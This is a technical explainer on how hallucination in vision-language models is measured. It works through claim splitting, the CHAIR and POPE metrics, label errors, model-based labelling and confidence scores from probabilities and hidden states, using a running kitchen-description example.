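Calibrating a confidence score requires claims already labelled true or false. Keyword annotations come as separate claims, but a vision-language model writes sentences, which a person or a program first has to split into claims. The splitting method and the source of the labels both affect every error rate that researchers compute afterwards.

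### Splitting the kitchen description

Researchers usually have a language model split the description into claims. Li, Yan and colleagues, whose error rates for LLaVA-1.5 appeared earlier, ask it for a numbered list of short, independent, self-contained claims. In *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation* (2025), Liu, Xuan and colleagues have a language model first pick out single facts according to a list of claim types, then turn each fact into a yes-or-no question such as "Is there a truck?" The list covers entities (whole things and their parts), attributes (colour, material, state, written text, count and others) and relations (positions and actions).

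The kitchen description was "A red kettle stands next to two mugs and an open can of pears. One of the burners is on." With counts as a separate type, it splits like this:

| Type | Claims |
| --- | --- |
| Object | There is a kettle. There are mugs. There is a can. There is a burner. |
| Attribute | The kettle is red. The can is open. The can holds pears. The burner is on. |
| Count | There are two mugs. |
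| Position | The kettle is next to the mugs. The kettle is next to the can. |
| Action | None. "Steam is rising from the kettle" would be one. |

This makes eleven claims. If we ignore the positions and merge "there is a can" with "it is open" and "there is a burner" with "it is on", we get the seven claims counted earlier. A coarser split would give four: a red kettle, two mugs, an open can of pears and a lit burner. If the can really holds peaches and everything else is right, the share of false claims is 9% with eleven claims, 14% with seven and 25% with four. *Molecular Facts* (2024), which deals with text, cites a comparison in which different splitting methods produced averages of 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography. Claim-level error rates are therefore comparable only if the same method produced the claims.

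*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), also on text, reports that a model checking a claim with several parts tends to accept the whole claim when the evidence supports only some of them, so splitting too little lets errors through. But splitting too much can change the meaning. Under the instructions in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026), "a red and blue car" stays one claim, because "the car is red" and "the car is blue" would contradict each other. "The ball is large and round" also stays one claim, but Liu and colleagues list size and shape as separate attributes, so the two methods would count that sentence differently.

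*Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) specifies as few claims as possible and forbids a general claim when a more specific one already includes it. For example, "there are mugs" should be left out if the claims include "there are two mugs". But if the image shows three mugs, the labels then don't record that the model was right about the mugs and wrong only about their number.

### Dependent, vague and undecidable claims

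If there is no kettle in the photograph, "there is a kettle" is false, and so are the claims about its colour and its two positions. That one mistake makes four of the eleven claims false. A labeller can avoid this by judging colour and positions only when the object is in the photograph, but then has to report how many claims were not judged.

Errors also depend on each other because each word affects the next. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) blocked a captioning model from using words for objects absent from the image, then compared the captions with the unblocked ones. After a false object, the rest of the sentence differed 47.3% of the time, and one false object could lead to another, such as a chair after a cat. The earlier calculation for a description with ten claims assumed independent errors. When errors cluster, more descriptions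 have no errors, and the descriptions that do have errors contain more of them.

A labeller must also be able to judge each claim without the text around it, as *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) requires. For example, a labeller can't judge "It is red" without knowing what "it" refers to.

Vague wording makes claims hard to label even when the image is clear. A labeller may not know, for example, how close the kettle must be to count as "next to" the mugs. Li, Yan and colleagues tell their labelling model to ignore minor differences, such as calling a slotted spoon a spoon. In their worked example, the claim "This image features several cute cats" counts as correct for an image of two cats. This leniency is reasonable for a casual description, but it lowers the measured error rate and lets a model score better by being vague. The splitter can also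 drop hedges. If a description reads "the can appears to hold pears" and the splitter writes "the can holds pears", the labeller judges a confident claim that the model never made.

Some claims can't be checked against the image. If the can's label faces away from the camera, the photograph doesn't show whether the can holds pears. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates objects that are definitely wrong given the image ("intrinsic" hallucination) from objects that can't be verified from it ("extrinsic"). With only two labels, a labeller has to mark the pears false, even though the can may hold pears. *Atomic Visual Entailment* uses three labels: the image supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The third label is useful because a guess that happens to be right about one can will be wrong about another.

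### Object lists

The oldest measure still in common use avoids most of these difficulties by checking only objects. Rohrbach and colleagues introduced it under the name CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It has two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = false objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = sentences with at least one false object ÷ all sentences

Suppose a model writes three captions, "a kitchen with an oven and a sink", "a cat on a bed" and "a cup beside a bowl", and the first image has no sink. One of the six objects mentioned is false, so CHAIRᵢ is 1/6, or 17%. One of the three sentences contains a false object, so CHAIRₛ is 1/3, or 33%. Models now write longer texts, so researchers usually compute CHAIRₛ over whole descriptions, which can be up to 512 tokens each in *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example.

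CHAIR finds objects by matching words against the 80 categories of MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. A list of synonyms maps "player" to "person", and special rules stop "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object counts as present if human annotators either outlined it in the image or mentioned it in a caption. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone made the measured hallucination rate too high. People call a coffee table a "table" in captions, but the outlines cover only dining tables, and captions often omit objects that are outlined.

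The object list is CHAIR's main limitation. MS-COCO has a category for cups but none for kettles, cans, pears or burners, so CHAIR could check at most one of the eleven claims about the kitchen, that there are mugs, and would miss the peaches.

CHAIR was still a clear improvement for its time. The usual scores compared a caption with captions written by people, and a model could score higher while naming more objects that weren't in the image. When developers trained one model directly on such a score (CIDEr), the score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, and the share of captions with a false object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. The false objects were mostly plausible. For example, when a caption named a sink that wasn't there, the word "kitchen" often came before it.

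Vision-language models' CHAIR scores depend heavily on the wording of the request. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) gave the same models two prompts, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". mPLUG-Owl's captions averaged 36 words with the first prompt and 99 with the second, and the share containing a false object rose from 25.4% to 76.8%. InstructBLIP stayed below 4% with both prompts, but its captions were only about eight words long. A low CHAIRₛ can therefore mean that a model is accurate or that it writes very little, and readers need the caption length to tell which.

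### Yes-or-no questions about objects

Li, Du and colleagues proposed asking about objects directly. Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), consists of six questions about each of 500 MS-COCO images, of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three are about objects in the image and three are about absent objects. The absent objects are random in the "random" variant. In the "popular" variant they are the most frequent objects in the collection that the image lacks, and in the "adversarial" variant they are the ones that most often appear with the objects in the image. InstructBLIP's accuracy was 88.7% on the random variant, 81.4% on the popular and 74.4% on the adversarial, so the model often said "yes" to an absent object that would have fitted the scene.

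POPE needs no parsing, and caption length doesn't affect it. The paper also claims that POPE is more stable than CHAIR, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. Across four wordings of the question, LLaVA's main score, F1, ranged only from 66.7 to 68.7, while its CHAIRᵢ ranged from 10.5% to 18.8% across four wordings of the caption request. But LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions, and a program that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 66.7 regardless of the wording.

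POPE also tests a model's answers to questions instead of the description itself. Answers and captions mostly agreed for the two models that Li, Du and colleagues checked. MiniGPT-4's captions mentioned only 5 of the 1,445 objects it had answered "no" to. When asked, it confirmed 961 of the 1,034 objects that its captions mentioned. Like CHAIR, POPE covers only whether objects exist, so a model can pass it and still get colours, numbers and the contents of cans wrong.

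Both measures are old, but researchers still use them. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) evaluates on POPE and adds similar questions about a collection with just 20 object categories.

### Errors in POPE's labels

POPE takes its answers from the MS-COCO outlines, which people drew for another purpose. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck all 500 images and agree on new labels.

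| Original answer | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels involve a similar object, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley as broccoli. The wrong "no" labels involve things that are easy to miss, such as a person behind glass. Neuhaus and Hein removed questions whose answer depends on a definition, such as whether a teddy bear is a bear.

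Correcting the labels changed which models looked best. Of 17 models, the 26-billion-parameter version of InternVL2.5 fell from first place to tenth on average F1, and the 78-billion-parameter version rose from twelfth to second. The smaller version had answered "yes" to 54% of the questions and the larger one to 44%. Many of the old "yes" labels were wrong, so models gained points for wrongly answering "yes" and lost them for correctly answering "no". The larger version had missed 254 objects according to the old labels, but only 78 according to the corrected ones. The top twelve models were within 1.4 points of each other on the old labels, so their order never meant much, but people did use it to choose between models.

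Wrong labels also make confidence scores look worse than they are. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that decides when to accept a model's answer without looking at the image more closely. On POPE, its reliability scores for the same answers had an AUROC of 80.5% with the old labels and 89.6% with the corrected ones. Of 234 answers that the system accepted after a single view of the image and that were counted as wrong under the old labels, 137 were right, 41 concerned ambiguous questions, and 56 were real errors.

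### Labels from people and from stronger models

Fixed object lists can't label free text, so newer datasets pay people to check descriptions against images. These datasets differ in how much text each label covers. In *HalDec-Bench* (2026), a sentence is labeled incorrect if any part of it is wrong. If the can holds peaches, not pears, the whole first sentence of the kitchen description is labeled incorrect, and the label doesn't show that the kettle and mugs were right. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) instead has annotators mark the fewest characters that would have to change, which here is the word "pears". Such marks are easy to convert into claim labels, unlike sentence labels.

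Careful reading is slow and expensive. The annotation company that checked long captions by Google's Gemini 3 Pro for *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) received 17 yuan for each caption with an error and 12 yuan for each correct one. The higher rate was meant to reflect the extra effort of finding errors and to encourage thorough checks, but it also rewards annotators for reporting errors that aren't there. The labels show that the type of error varied with the kind of image. The captions mostly got positions wrong on film stills and posters, misread text on charts and screenshots, and mistook colours and kinds of object on nature photographs. A calibration set of nature photographs would therefore be a poor basis for trusting the text that a model reads from a chart.

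The cheaper alternative is to have a stronger model label the claims. Li, Yan and colleagues gave GPT-4o each image and its claims and asked it to mark five types of error: object, attribute, position, action and count. They penalised each object error 3 points and any other error 1, reasoning that people generally consider invented objects more harmful. But for a household with a peach allergy, mistaking canned peaches for pears is worse than inventing a third mug. The penalty for the peach mistake is 3 points if the labeller treats the pears as an object and 1 if it treats them as an attribute of the can.

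To check GPT-4o's labels, two people independently labelled 1,182 claims that LLaVA-1.5 had made about 50 images. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between raters where 1 is perfect, was 0.85. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with GPT-4o almost as well, at 0.81. These are good values, but LLaVA-1.5 was the least accurate of the four models tested, and its mistakes may be easier to spot than those of a better model. GPT-4o also labelled claims by GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same developer, and the two people did not check those labels. If both models misperceive an image in the same way, GPT-4o will mark the false claim true.

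Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, used the newer GPT-5.4 to label claims about birds, cars, dogs and invoices. One person reviewed 372 of the claims and agreed with 86.0% of the labels. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

GPT-5.4 had labelled 54.3% of these claims true. With a nearly even split, two raters who guess would agree about half the time, so kappa is roughly (0.86 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.72, close to the reported 0.71. This is conventionally considered substantial agreement, but the person and the model still disagreed on about 52 claims, or one in seven. Because only one person reviewed the claims, we can't tell whether the person or the model was right in those cases.

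A model may not be competent to judge claims about specialised images. For chest X-rays, Li, Yan and colleagues therefore also gave GPT-4o the radiologist's report and counted a claim as correct only if the report supported it. GPT-4o then mainly compares two texts, which it does well. But a finding that is visible in the X-ray and missing from the report counts as an error, though a "plausible" one with the lowest penalty. Correct annotations of Corel photographs were likewise counted as errors when the photographs' keywords omitted them.

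### What label errors do to an error rate

Let f be the true share of false claims, s the chance that the labeller catches a false claim, and e the chance that it wrongly marks a true claim false. Then

measured error rate = f × s + (1 − f) × e

Suppose a labeller is wrong about 14% of true claims and 14% of false ones, which is the error rate implied by the disagreement over GPT-5.4's labels if the person was always right. Given 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, the labeller would catch 43 of the false claims and wrongly mark 133 of the 950 true ones as false. The measured error rate would be 17.6%, more than three times the true rate of 5%, and about three quarters of the claims marked false would be true.

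A second model with a true error rate of 10% would have a measured rate of 21.2%, so it would look only slightly worse than the first despite making twice as many errors. Label errors make up a larger share of the measured error rate when the model is better. If half the claims were false, the two kinds of labelling mistake would cancel out and the measured rate would be correct.

If a sample checked by people gives s and e, one can undo the distortion:

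f = (measured rate − e) ÷ (s − e)

In the example this is (0.176 − 0.14) ÷ (0.86 − 0.14) = 0.05. The correction works only if s and e are accurate for the claims being labelled. A single agreement figure isn't enough to compute the correction, because it doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms. The measured rate can also be about right while many labels are wrong. With s = 0.7 and e = 0.02, the labeller marks 54 of the 1,000 claims false, close to the true 50, but 19 of those 54 are true, and it misses 15 of the false claims.

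Correcting well-calibrated scores with faulty labels makes the scores worse, as with Corel's missing keywords. If a perfectly calibrated model scores a set of claims at 0.99, a labeller with a 14% error rate will mark only about 85% of them true.

Error rates for whole descriptions are even more sensitive to labelling mistakes. If a labeller wrongly marks 2% of true claims as false, a flawless description with 20 claims has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of having at least one claim marked false.

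Atabuzzaman and colleagues measured how random label errors affect a filter that withholds claims scoring below a threshold. They flipped some of the labels used to set the threshold for LLaVA-1.5, then tested the resulting filter against the original labels.

| Labels flipped | Average share of false claims among those kept | Descriptions withheld entirely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5.4% | 25.0% |
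| 5% | 1.2% | 53.5% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 67.8% |
| 15% | below 0.1% | 77.1% |

Random labelling errors made the claims look less reliable than they were, so the procedure chose a stricter threshold, which made the user safer but left far fewer descriptions. Systematic errors are more dangerous, as Atabuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge. If the labelling model mistakes peaches for pears, as the describing model does, it will mark those false claims true and the threshold will be too low. Any guarantee based on the labels will then cover only whether claims agree with the labelling model.

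### Published error rates for developers' models

Li, Yan and colleagues also report at least one error in 85.0% of descriptions by Microsoft's Phi-3.5-vision, 79.3% by Meta's Llama 3.2 (11B) and 49.3% by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. These outside researchers asked for detailed descriptions of everyday scenes and used GPT-4o as the labeller. The ranking is probably right, since the gaps are large. The percentages are less certain, because wrongly marking a few claims per hundred as errors would account for a good part of the 49.3%. The models date from 2024, so the figures shouldn't be applied to the models of 2026.

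A developer's hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is measured per claim or per description, how long the descriptions are, what the images show and who labelled them. A blind user could learn little about how well the model reads medicine labels from its rate on short captions of everyday photographs.

### Omission

Suppose the model had said only "A red kettle stands next to two mugs." Every claim is true, but the woman in the kitchen doesn't learn that a burner is on. She may even assume the sentence lists everything on the counter and reach across the counter. This description gets a perfect score on measures that count false claims, and so would an empty one. Li, Yan and colleagues define the penalty for an empty response as zero and explicitly exclude omissions.

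There is a case for treating false claims and omissions separately. Rohrbach and colleagues point out that captions are summaries, so nobody expects them to list everything. They also cite research in which blind people differed over whether they preferred complete or correct captions, though many preferred correct ones. But a model can make fewer false claims just by making fewer claims, so a hallucination rate should be reported with a measure of coverage.

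The simplest measure of coverage is recall, the share of the objects in the image that the description mentions. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports it together with CHAIR. Liu and colleagues' method rewrites a description after checking its claims. On AMBER, a benchmark that also measures coverage, the method reduced false objects while coverage stayed about the same. The coverage result is needed to rule out that the method simply deleted text.

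Recall treats all objects alike, so a description gains as much from mentioning a spoon as from mentioning a knife. It also doesn't measure whether a description mentions a lit burner if the object list has no burners or doesn't record whether they are on. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* extracts single facts from a reference description and gives each one a weight. Checking a new description against these facts would show that it left out the burner, if the reference included it and someone had given it a high weight. The right weights depend on the reader, since a lit burner matters more to someone about to reach across the counter than to a librarian cataloguing kitchen photographs.

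Withholding doubtful claims also creates omissions. If "one of the burners is on" has a score of 0.6 and the threshold is 0.8, the filter removes the claim the woman most needed to hear. The measured error rate then falls if the claim was false and hardly changes if it was true.

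## Scoring a claim from the model's probabilities and internal states

A system can use scores to decide which claims to keep, for example keeping a claim with a score of 0.9 and withholding one with a score of 0.6. Someone who runs an openly available model on their own computer can compute these scores from the model's token probabilities or from its internal states, which are the lists of numbers it produces while computing those probabilities. Some online services return the token probabilities but not the internal states, and phone app users normally get neither.

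The simplest way to measure the compute a score requires is to count forward passes, each of which runs an image and a text through the model once. Writing a description takes one pass per token, but computing the probability of every token in an existing text takes only one pass in total.

### Token probability

The cheapest score is the probability that the model gave a token when it wrote it:

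score(yₜ) = p(yₜ | X, V, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The model computes this number anyway, so using it takes no extra computation. The main problem is that a low value can reflect the choice of wording instead of doubt about the fact. Suppose the model gives "kettle" 0.48 and "teapot" 0.41, and later gives "pears" 0.48 and "peaches" 0.41. "Kettle" and "pears" get the same score, although the first near-tie is between two names for one object and the second is about what is in the can. Adding up the probabilities of synonyms would raise the kettle's score to 0.89, but a program would then have to decide which words are synonyms in that sentence. The order in which the description mentions objects has a similar effect. "Kettle" gets a low probability if the model could just as well have started with the mugs.

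Most claims contain several tokens, so scoring a claim requires combining their probabilities. Suppose the four words of "open can of pears" have probabilities of 0.30, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.48. The average is 0.66, and it would still be 0.56 if "pears" had only 0.08, because the high probabilities of "can" and "of" keep it up. The minimum is 0.30, but it comes from "open", which may be low only because the model could have left the word out. The product is 0.13, and it shrinks with every added word, so long claims look worse than short ones. Using only the probability of "pears" works best here, but it requires knowing in advance which word matters.

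In *Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness* (2023), Petryk, Whitehead and colleagues tested both ways of using token probabilities on OFA, a captioning model. For whole sentences they used Winoground, which pairs images whose captions use the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". The average token probability picked the right image for both captions 27% of the time, compared with 10.25% for OFA's own image-text matching score, 25% for random guessing and 88.5% for people. The method did much better when the researchers knew which word to look at. On captions where only the verb could be wrong, the verb's probability picked the right one of two images 89.5% of the time, compared with 81.2% for the matching score.

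They also trained a small network to estimate whether a token is right. For training, they gave OFA the beginning of a human-written caption, such as "a dog", and let it predict the next word. The prediction counted as correct if any human caption with the same beginning continued with that word. For one picture of a dog, "sleeping", "asleep" and "laying" were all correct and "standing" was wrong. The network can therefore learn to accept different wordings of the same fact, but only if some annotator used them.

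To reduce hallucinations, Petryk and colleagues had OFA generate 25 captions for each image and took the most probable one in which every object word scored above a cut-off. They used separate images to choose the cut-off that accepted the most real objects while keeping 99% of accepted objects real. If no caption passed, they used the original one. The table gives CHAIR results for the largest version of OFA on 20,252 images.

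| Score used to choose the caption | Captions with a false object | Share of mentioned objects that are false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original caption) | 2.79% | 1.78% |
| Token probability | 1.81% | 1.24% |
| Trained network | 1.74% | 1.17% |

The abstract reports a relative reduction of 30%, which matches a second test in which the share of false objects fell from 2.0% to 1.4%. In the table, the reduction is 38% for captions and 34% for objects, but only 20% and 11% for the smallest version of OFA. Plain token probability accounts for most of the gain. When the researchers used the network's training data to improve OFA instead, token probability reduced the share of captions with a false object to 1.49%, so the data were more useful for improving OFA than for training the network.

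The 99% target was also less demanding than it sounds, because 98.2% of the objects named in the original captions were already present in the images. These were short captions of everyday scenes, and current models write much longer ones.

Some of the chosen captions replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "car" with "vehicle" or "apples" with "fruit". The early annotation researchers had achieved a similar effect by merging words. The network also rejected "table" for some images that showed a table, because the human annotations it was trained on often left tables out. Petryk and colleagues caution that the probabilities are uncalibrated.

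With current models, a program splits the description into claims, so a claim such as "there is a burner" uses words that the describing model never wrote. To score the claim, one can trace it back to the word "burners" in the description, or run the model again to get the probabilities of the claim's own words. The second option measures how likely the model is to use the program's wording.

### The ratio with and without the image

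A word can be probable because the image shows the thing or because the text makes it likely. Li, Yan and colleagues try to separate the two by comparing a claim's probability with and without the image:

score(C) = log p(C | X, V) − log p(C | X)

C is the claim, X the request and V the visual tokens. A score of zero means that the image did not change the claim's probability, and a high score means that the image made the claim much more likely. The score uses a ratio because many hallucinations seem to occur when the model's expectations about language outweigh the image.

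The table applies the formula to invented probabilities for single words, with natural logarithms.

| Word | With the image | Without the image | Log ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "sink", with no sink in the photograph | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| "sink", with a sink in plain view | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| "pears" | 0.48 | 0.02 | 3.18 |
| "peaches" | 0.41 | 0.03 | 2.61 |

The missing sink has a higher probability than the pears because kitchens usually have sinks, but its ratio is close to zero, as intended. The real sink also has a low ratio. Since no probability exceeds 1, the ratio can't exceed −log p(C | X), which is 0.69 for a word that already has a probability of 0.5 without the image. A threshold of 1 would therefore remove every sink, including real ones. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* acknowledges the same limitation for a related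 method, which may penalise correct descriptions of typical scenes.

The ratio also doesn't show whether "pears" or "peaches" is correct. The image clearly shows canned fruit, which makes both words much more likely, so whichever one the model writes will get a high ratio. The ratio measures how much the image influenced the claim, and a misread label influences it just as strongly as one read correctly.

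The ratio also depends on the earlier text. Once a description has mentioned a kettle, a second mention is easy to predict without the image, so its ratio drops even though the evidence is the same. The same paper compared the probabilities of all possible next tokens with and without the image, at each step of one caption by LLaVA-1.5. For many tokens in the caption, the two sets of probabilities were nearly the same, and the image changed them most at the beginnings of sentences.

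The ratio takes one extra pass without the image if the description's own words are scored, or two passes per claim if the claims are reworded. Li and colleagues compared the ratio with the two probabilities it combines and with small separate models that measure how well a text fits an image. On chest X-rays and invoices, a separate model let them keep more claims at the same error rate than the ratio or either probability did. The same was true of everyday scenes described by LLaVA-1.5, but when the other three vision models described such scenes, the advantage was smaller or absent. The ratio is plausible, but these results give little reason to rely on it alone.

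### The probability of "Yes"

Another way to avoid the wording problem is to have the model answer every claim with the same two words. Atabuzzaman and colleagues give the model the image and one claim, ask whether the claim is true, and request "Yes" or "No" as the answer. They don't let the model write the answer. Instead, they read the probabilities of the two words at the position where the answer would begin:

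score(C) = P(Yes) ÷ (P(Yes) + P(No))

Dividing the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No" corrects for probability that goes to other words. If "Yes" has 0.06, "No" has 0.02 and the rest goes to openings such as "The", the score is 0.75. This makes claims comparable but hides that the model gave only 8% of its probability to the two permitted answers. Unlike asking for a stated confidence, this method doesn't have the model write a number.

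This method requires one pass per claim, or eleven for the kitchen description if we use the finest split. It doesn't need hidden states or extra training, and it works with online services that return enough token probabilities.

In one of the paper's examples, LLaVA-1.5 describes a photograph of three baseball players. Four true claims, such as that the players are wearing uniforms, scored between 0.947 and 0.972. The false claim that each player is holding a bat scored 0.619. A claim about the players' camaraderie, also labelled false, scored 0.882. In a second example, a picture of a pizza, the true claim that there is a wine glass on the table scored 0.927, just below the cut-off of 0.940, so the filter removed it.

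These scores rank the claims fairly well, but the method doesn't ensure that they are calibrated. On everyday scenes, LLaVA-1.5's false claims averaged 0.66 and its true claims 0.86. For Qwen3-VL, a newer model from Alibaba, the averages were 0.77 and 0.93.

Models typically fail by agreeing with whatever the claim asserts. In an extreme case, LLaVA tends to answer "yes" to nearly every question on POPE. A constant bias toward agreement does not change the ranking of claims, because it raises all the scores, and a threshold set on labelled claims can correct for it. The bias is harmful when it is stronger for plausible claims, because it then raises the score of an invented sink in a kitchen more than that of an invented bathtub.

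### Hidden states

A language model computes its probabilities in a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its hidden state, which is 4,096 numbers long in a typical model with seven billion parameters. The hidden state after the last layer determines the probabilities of the next token, so earlier hidden states may contain information that those probabilities leave out. Using hidden states requires a copy of the model.

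Atabuzzaman and colleagues test a simple score of this kind. It is based on earlier findings that hidden states change more in the last layers when the model is writing something false. They average each token's hidden states over the last four layers, average them again over the eight layers before those, and compute the cosine similarity of the two averages:

score(C) = (1 ÷ number of tokens) × Σ cos(middle average, late average)

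The cosine is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The score and the "Yes" probability come from the same pass, so using both takes no more compute than using one.

For LLaVA-1.5 on everyday scenes, the average score was 0.8689 for true claims and 0.8674 for false ones. With thousands of claims, even this small difference is statistically significant (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹), but it is of little use for judging a single claim. AUROC was 0.556, only slightly better than guessing.

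The choice of layers also matters. Comparing the second quarter of the layers with the last quarter raised AUROC on invoices from 0.530 to 0.628 for Phi-3.5-vision, but lowered it from 0.536 to 0.471 for LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of birds, dogs and cars. An AUROC below 0.5 means that false claims tended to score higher than true ones, so someone who applies this score to a new model can't know in advance whether a high value suggests that a claim is true.

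A trained classifier can find less obvious patterns. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation* trained a small neural network to detect inaccurate tokens in LLaVA-1.5's captions from each token's last hidden state. The training data were captions of 2,000 images, with labels from three object detection programs. The paper compared three inputs: the hidden state with the image, the hidden state for the same text without the image, and the difference between the two. The table shows the precision and recall for each input.

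| Input to the classifier | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden state without the image | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Hidden state with the image | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Difference between the two | 0.77 | 0.67 |

The classifier did almost as well without the image as with it, which means that much of what it learned can't involve comparing the words with the picture. The paper attributes this to the position of errors. In 16,000 captions that another model, InstructBLIP, wrote and people checked, most errors were in the later parts, so a classifier can do well by flagging the ends of long captions. The training labels may add to this, because the labeling procedure marked most of a sentence as inaccurate if it contained one false object.

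Subtracting the two hidden states removes some of what they share, which probably explains the better result in the last row. The subtraction requires two passes, and each new model needs a new classifier because hidden states differ between models. According to the paper, its classifier is also tied to the captioning task. *HaloProbe* (2026) gives its detector the position and repetition of each word as separate inputs, along with token scores and measures of how strongly the word draws on the image. Researchers can then at least test how much the position contributes.

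When the researchers used their classifier to drop doubtful sentences from captions, the share of captions with a false object fell from 47.2% to 34.0% at a lenient setting and to 16.2% at a strict one. But recall of the objects in the image also fell, from 79.5% to 73.8% and 61.1% respectively, and the strict setting made captions about 40% shorter.

### Reading words out of the image tokens

All the scores so far start from the text. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, instead looked for object words in the hidden states of the visual tokens. They used the logit lens, a technique from research on text models. At its last layer, a language model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W to get a score for every word in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The logit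 lens applies the same two steps to hidden states from earlier layers, and here to positions that hold parts of the image. For an object o, the score is the highest probability found anywhere:

score(o) = max over layers l and image positions i of softmax(W × hₗ(i))ₒ

In LLaVA-1.5, the image takes up a 24 × 24 grid of positions. If "kettle" has a probability of 0.7 at one of them in some layer, the kettle's score is 0.7, even if the probability is close to zero everywhere else. The method needs no training and no extra pass, since the model processes the image anyway, but it requires many multiplications with a large matrix.

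Jiang and colleagues tested this on objects that LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP mentioned in captions of 5,000 images. The new score's AUROC was 44.68% higher than that of the object word's output probability for LLaVA-1.5, and 50.10% higher for InstructBLIP. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, the output probability's AUROC was at most 0.69 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.67 for InstructBLIP. The output probability was therefore a weak baseline, but the new score clearly contained information that it lacked.

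Two further results suggest that the readout is related to the image. In LLaVA-1.5, the positions with the highest probability for an object tended to be where the object was. Object outlines drawn from these positions alone classified 76.2% of pixels correctly on a standard test, compared with 67.3% for outlines based on the model's attention to the image.

The researchers also edited the hidden states. They subtracted an object word's component from all the image positions and had the model write the caption again. Hallucinated objects targeted this way disappeared from LLaVA-1.5's captions 86.0% of the time, compared with 6.9% for objects that were actually in the image. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the model uses what the logit lens reads. It also suggests that hallucinated objects are usually only weakly present in the image positions.

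The readout measures whether the hidden state at some position resembles the states from which the model would produce the word "kettle". It can be high when the object is missing, so it doesn't establish what the model "saw". The image may contain something that only looks like a kettle. The language model's layers also combine information from different parts of the image, so the hidden state at a position near a plate and a knife may come to resemble those that produce "fork", because forks often appear with plates and knives.

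A low readout is also ambiguous. When the model splits an uncommon word into several tokens, Jiang and colleagues use the highest probability among them, so their score for "hot dog" could be high because of something hot in the image. They tested the score mainly on single objects, and it doesn't extend easily to the claim that one of the burners is on, because "on" isn't an object with a location in the image.

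Lai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Lens Score*, show that readouts from image positions can give a high probability to an object that isn't there, such as a bag in a skiing scene. Some of these errors occur because objects share details, such as the silvery metal of a spoon and a knife. They found that the scores of real and hallucinated objects overlap less when they applied the logit lens to the words of the request, such as "Please describe the image in detail." These words come after the image in the input, so their hidden states can combine evidence from the whole image. AUROC was at least 8% better than with the image positions for every model they compared. Their final score combines the two readouts with measures of how similar the object word's hidden state is to those of the image and the request.

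*Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) uses the logit lens differently. Its detector first finds the object words by their higher attention to the image. Attention doesn't show whether an object is real, so the detector then checks each object word with the logit lens. Finally, it hides the image areas that received the most attention, in order to sort the false objects into two types that need different corrections.

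### How the signals compare

Most of these papers test one new score against a few older ones on their own data, which makes their results hard to compare. Atabuzzaman and colleagues tested four signals on the same claims. The claims came from five models' descriptions of everyday scenes, and from two of those models' descriptions of invoices and of birds, dogs and cars. One signal comes from CLIP, a separate model that measures how well a text and an image match. The table gives each signal's AUROC.

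| Images and model | CLIP | Token probability | Similarity between layers | Probability of "Yes" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday scenes, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.631 | 0.611 | 0.556 | 0.819 |
| Everyday scenes, Phi-3.5-vision | 0.523 | 0.555 | 0.576 | 0.763 |
| Everyday scenes, Llama 3.2 | 0.519 | 0.531 | 0.488 | 0.716 |
| Everyday scenes, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.512 | 0.579 | 0.527 | 0.739 |
| Everyday scenes, Qwen3-VL | 0.516 | 0.605 | 0.566 | 0.699 |
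| Birds, dogs and cars, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.655 | 0.652 | 0.536 | 0.765 |
| Birds, dogs and cars, Phi-3.5-vision | 0.536 | 0.583 | 0.530 | 0.770 |
| Invoices, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.631 | 0.493 | 0.575 | 0.728 |
| Invoices, Phi-3.5-vision | 0.597 | 0.537 | 0.530 | 0.677 |

The probability of "Yes" scored highest in all nine rows, by a wide margin. The other signals often scored close to 0.5. On invoices, LLaVA-1.5's token probabilities were slightly higher for false claims than for true ones, perhaps because a wrong amount is as easy to write as the right one.

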